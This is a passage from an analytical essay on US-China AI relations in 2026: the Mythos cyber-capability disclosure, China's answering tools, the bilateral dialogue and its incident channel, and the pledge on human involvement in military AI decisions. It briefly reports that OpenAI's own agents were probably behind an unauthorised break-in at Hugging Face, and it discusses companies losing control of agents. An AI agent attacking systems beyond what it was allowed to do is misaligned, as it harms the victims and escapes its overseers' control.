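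He might have done so later. Adamski expected other developers to follow soon, and in May AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on its simulated company network. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would probably have learned within a few months what such models could do, from another company, a government test or a real attack. The announcement gave defenders some of that time, which they used to find thousands of flaws.

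Disclosure also reduced the risk that officials would blame the wrong attacker. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had said nothing, American officials would have known that somebody had attacked an important AI company, and many would have suspected criminals or a foreign state. A mistaken belief that China was behind it would have been a stronger reason to race than anything in OpenAI's report. Disclosure has this benefit only when rivals or victims would notice the incident anyway, but such incidents may become common.

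The public evidence suggests that the demonstrations of 2026 pushed Washington towards better defences and voluntary testing, but not towards slowing down. They may have had a larger effect in secret. Intelligence agencies were discussing the uses of Mythos within days of its announcement, and if they expanded their own hacking programmes as a result, the budgets would be classified.

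## China's response and the talks between the two governments

In April 2026 China reportedly asked Anthropic for a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, and the company refused, so Chinese officials could read the announcement of the model but could not try it. Their response is a test of whether demonstrations of dangerous capabilities push rivals to race.

### A Chinese answer to Mythos

The clearest public call to match Mythos came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360. At a conference in Beijing on 24 June, he presented two tools named after weapons in a martial-arts novel: Tulongfeng, which looks for software flaws, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes him, from 360's transcript, as saying that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". *China develops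 extremely 'powerful weapon' that has flipped the AI race* (Lepore, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* translated this as "solely in American hands". "Others" is probably closer to his words, but he was talking about Mythos, so his audience knew he meant the United States.

Zhou argued that China needed an equivalent of the model as a deterrent. In The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he called the model's abilities "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era" and said nuclear powers had avoided nuclear war because each could deter the other. He also feared "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese software for weaknesses but China could not scan theirs.

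Critics of demonstrations predict this reaction, but Zhou was responding to more than the demonstration. He cited the American ban on foreigners using Fable 5, imposed 12 days before his speech, as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Restricting a dangerous model may be sensible, but this ban strengthened his case for building a Chinese one.

There is little evidence of how good Tulongfeng is. 360 claimed that the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The authorities may still have been checking the rest. Reuters could not verify the figures, and The Decoder says 360 published no independent tests. A count of flaws is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious they are.

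Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. He said 360 made up the difference by combining models with automated tools and its own security expertise. The method is plausible. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest in the summer of 2026 with open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The contestants looked for flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Tenzai's engineers deserve some of the credit, and the contest did not test 360's tool, but it shows that a good team can get excellent results from a Chinese model.

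Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, expected a Chinese model in the same class as Mythos before the first quarter of 2027. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, one would arrive earlier, between August and November 2026. China could therefore expect to match Mythos fairly soon through ordinary commercial progress, without a crash programme.

Zhou also had a commercial interest. Like Robin Li of Baidu, who proposed a state AI programme before AlphaGo's famous match, he was asking his country to value what his company makes. Zhou belongs to China's top political advisory body, which gives him access to officials, but its members do not make policy. His speech shows that a prominent person could use Mythos to argue for racing, and that the authorities did not mind him doing so in public. Government funding or a military order that officials justified by pointing to Mythos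 would be much stronger evidence that it led the government to race.

### Weaknesses at home

Until 2026, Chinese policymakers worried mostly about immediate harms such as deepfakes and risks to children, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. In September the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could jeopardise national security. A small team of programmers in California had recently announced that it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. The team did not release the worm.

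The worm was a capability demonstration that targeted something a very large number of Chinese people use. When American generals learned in 1997 that their networks were open to attack, they wanted protection, and Chinese officials may well have felt the same. But the Chinese would also have noticed that Americans built the worm. AFP mentions the worm alongside the spy chief's warning but doesn't claim that one led to the other. The warning is ambiguous, since an official can use a threat to national security to justify either stricter rules for AI or a larger budget for hackers.

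Two analysts who spoke to AFP thought the events of 2026 had made Beijing take AI safety more seriously. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, said jumps in capability, incidents that acted as "warning shots", and the automation of AI development had all moved safety up the government's list of priorities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said both powers were developing a more realistic understanding of the risks, which made cooperation more urgent.

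Tse added that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. A government that thinks this way can respond to an accident with new rules, and has less reason to stop development or to risk everything to be first.

A Chinese think tank also used Mythos to argue for cooperation, six weeks before Zhou used it to argue for a deterrent. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published an essay that cited the model as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. The essay, summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries towards effective rules.

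However, both sides of this Chinese debate existed before Mythos, which gave people who already wanted talks a good example to cite. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks with the United States in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February.

### The fear of being held back

Sun also told AFP that China worried "security" might become "a tool to restrict its technological development". The early-warning model includes the same suspicion, that a rival is exaggerating a danger to slow the other side down.

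Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thought China could exchange incident reports and testing methods with the United States, but would not accept rules set by Washington alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers.

American officials have given the Chinese some grounds for this fear. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may believe this, but a Chinese official would take it as an argument that safety requires China to stay behind.

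Petr Svab of *The Epoch Times* makes a stronger claim. He cites unnamed insiders who said Beijing suspected that American safety initiatives were really meant to find out what Chinese AI could do and where it was weak. The newspaper is strongly hostile to the Chinese government, so its anonymous sources deserve little weight. The suspicion is still reasonable, because anyone who tests a model thoroughly learns its strengths.

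The distrust is mutual. On 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the American models' answers. American officials who believe this have reason to fear that anything they share about a model will help a competitor.

Mutual suspicion can also be a reason to talk. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy says deep mistrust makes this mistake easier to make. If July's break-in had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might have spent days wondering whether the US government had ordered it.

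Xiao therefore thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower work, such as exchanges on safety testing, parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Each government could want these measures without trusting the other's intentions.

### From Geneva to the September summit

The two governments had tried official talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed it.

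Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman saying that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. Bessent said the American aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, which the two governments could agree on while still racing each other.

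Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had still not held official talks in more than two years, given the growing number of incidents. The first dialogue took place later that month, about four months after the Beijing summit. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

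That setting makes China's motives harder to judge. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that in 2024 China treated AI talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans cared more about security. If this is still true, China's willingness to discuss AI safety could reflect its hopes for trade as much as any fear of AI.

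After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced the arrangement in almost identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", another exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". It quotes China's State Council as announcing an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council did not use it in the quoted passage.

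The difference in names would matter only if someone later argued that the channel did not cover an ordinary AI system because it was not "super intelligence". Both governments left more serious gaps. In mid-November there was still no public account of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

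Specialists disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed from one country to the other, but might not meet Chan's.

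Triolo also thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. That would not ensure a prompt warning, because a company cannot report an attack it does not know its agents carried out. The channel might be most useful if the victim's government used it to ask whether one of the other country's companies had lost control of an agent.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* is modeled on long-running talks between the two countries about military encounters at sea. It finds that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. An incident channel is narrow enough, but the wider dialogue covers AI's "risks and benefits" and has so far depended on summits and trade talks that either side could cancel over an unrelated issue.

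### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. News reports from the next two days describe their conversation about AI but no separate session between officials. The leaders' meeting may have counted as the promised exchange, or officials may still have had to hold one before the end of the month. By 21 November there was no sign that the governments had exchanged testing methods.

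Bessent announced the most concrete result on American television the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Bessent first said the agreement applied to "any military decisions" and then spoke of launching a "major military operation". Under the second version, a commander could start an operation and leave AI to choose targets within it.

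Xi's own statement was broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports him saying that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That remark did not mention the armed forces. Neither account explains how one country could check the other's compliance, which would be difficult because satellites cannot show whether a human is present in a command centre.

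Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Beijing hoped being friendly to Trump would prevent more restrictions. Xi therefore had a reason to sound cooperative on AI, whatever he thought of its dangers.

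### Whether cooperation and racing rose together

The table sets the main joint steps of 2026 beside competitive acts and statements from about the same time.

| 2026 | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Leaders agree to hold AI talks | US bars foreigners from two Anthropic models; 360 presents its answer to Mythos |
| September | First dialogue; agreement on an incident channel | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying; Trump says he wants to keep the American lead |
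| November | Bessent reports a pledge on human involvement in military decisions | US tightens chip rules; China threatens countermeasures |

Cooperation and competition increased in the same months, so 2026 was a year of both caution and racing. The competitive measures had greater consequences, though. The chip rules take something valuable from Chinese companies, while a telephone line and a few meetings slow nobody down. Neither government agreed to delay a model or give up a capability. Only the military pledge, if kept, would limit what they do with AI.

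Chris McGuire, a former White House security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. The game theorists' models suggest much the same about close races.

An incident channel could make racing a little more attractive. In the worked example of two states choosing whether to race, a lower chance of disaster gives each state more reason to race. If officials believe the channel will stop an accident from becoming a war, they have one less reason to slow down. This is a poor argument against the channel, because both countries were already racing without it.

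Demonstrations only partly explain the steps in either column. Washington began restricting chips in 2022, and The Straits Times links the latest rules to divisions within the Trump administration. Among China's competitive steps, 360's tool is the most clearly connected to Mythos. The incident channel looks like a response to the summer's break-ins, and its purpose fits them well, but the governments named no incident in the sentences announcing it.

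### How well these sources represent Beijing

Chinese officials argue about AI mostly in private, unlike American officials, who do so in hearings, leaks and lawsuits. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that AI safety issues do not "get litigated or go viral in public in China". Outsiders therefore have to rely on a few brief official statements and the opinions of people who are free to comment.

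The official statements are the best evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to commit itself to, but they are weaker evidence that demonstrations changed its mind. China's 2017 plan already called for AI to be safe and controllable, so Xi could have spoken of human control even if he had not known about Mythos. The spy chief's warning is more interesting because he belongs to the security establishment, but a public warning may leave out what his agency intends to do.

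Scholars such as Sun, Xiao and Cai influence the debate in China but do not set policy. The scholars foreign journalists quote are also likely to favour contact with foreigners. Officers who want a Chinese equivalent of Mythos for their hacking units have no reason to speak to AFP, so press reports probably make Chinese opinion look more cooperative than it is. Zhou's speech has the opposite bias, because his business benefits from fear of American hackers.

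Averaging these views would not give China's position. A government can hold talks about AI accidents through its commerce ministry while its spies and soldiers try to obtain the strongest hacking model they can, and those efforts would leave almost no public trace.
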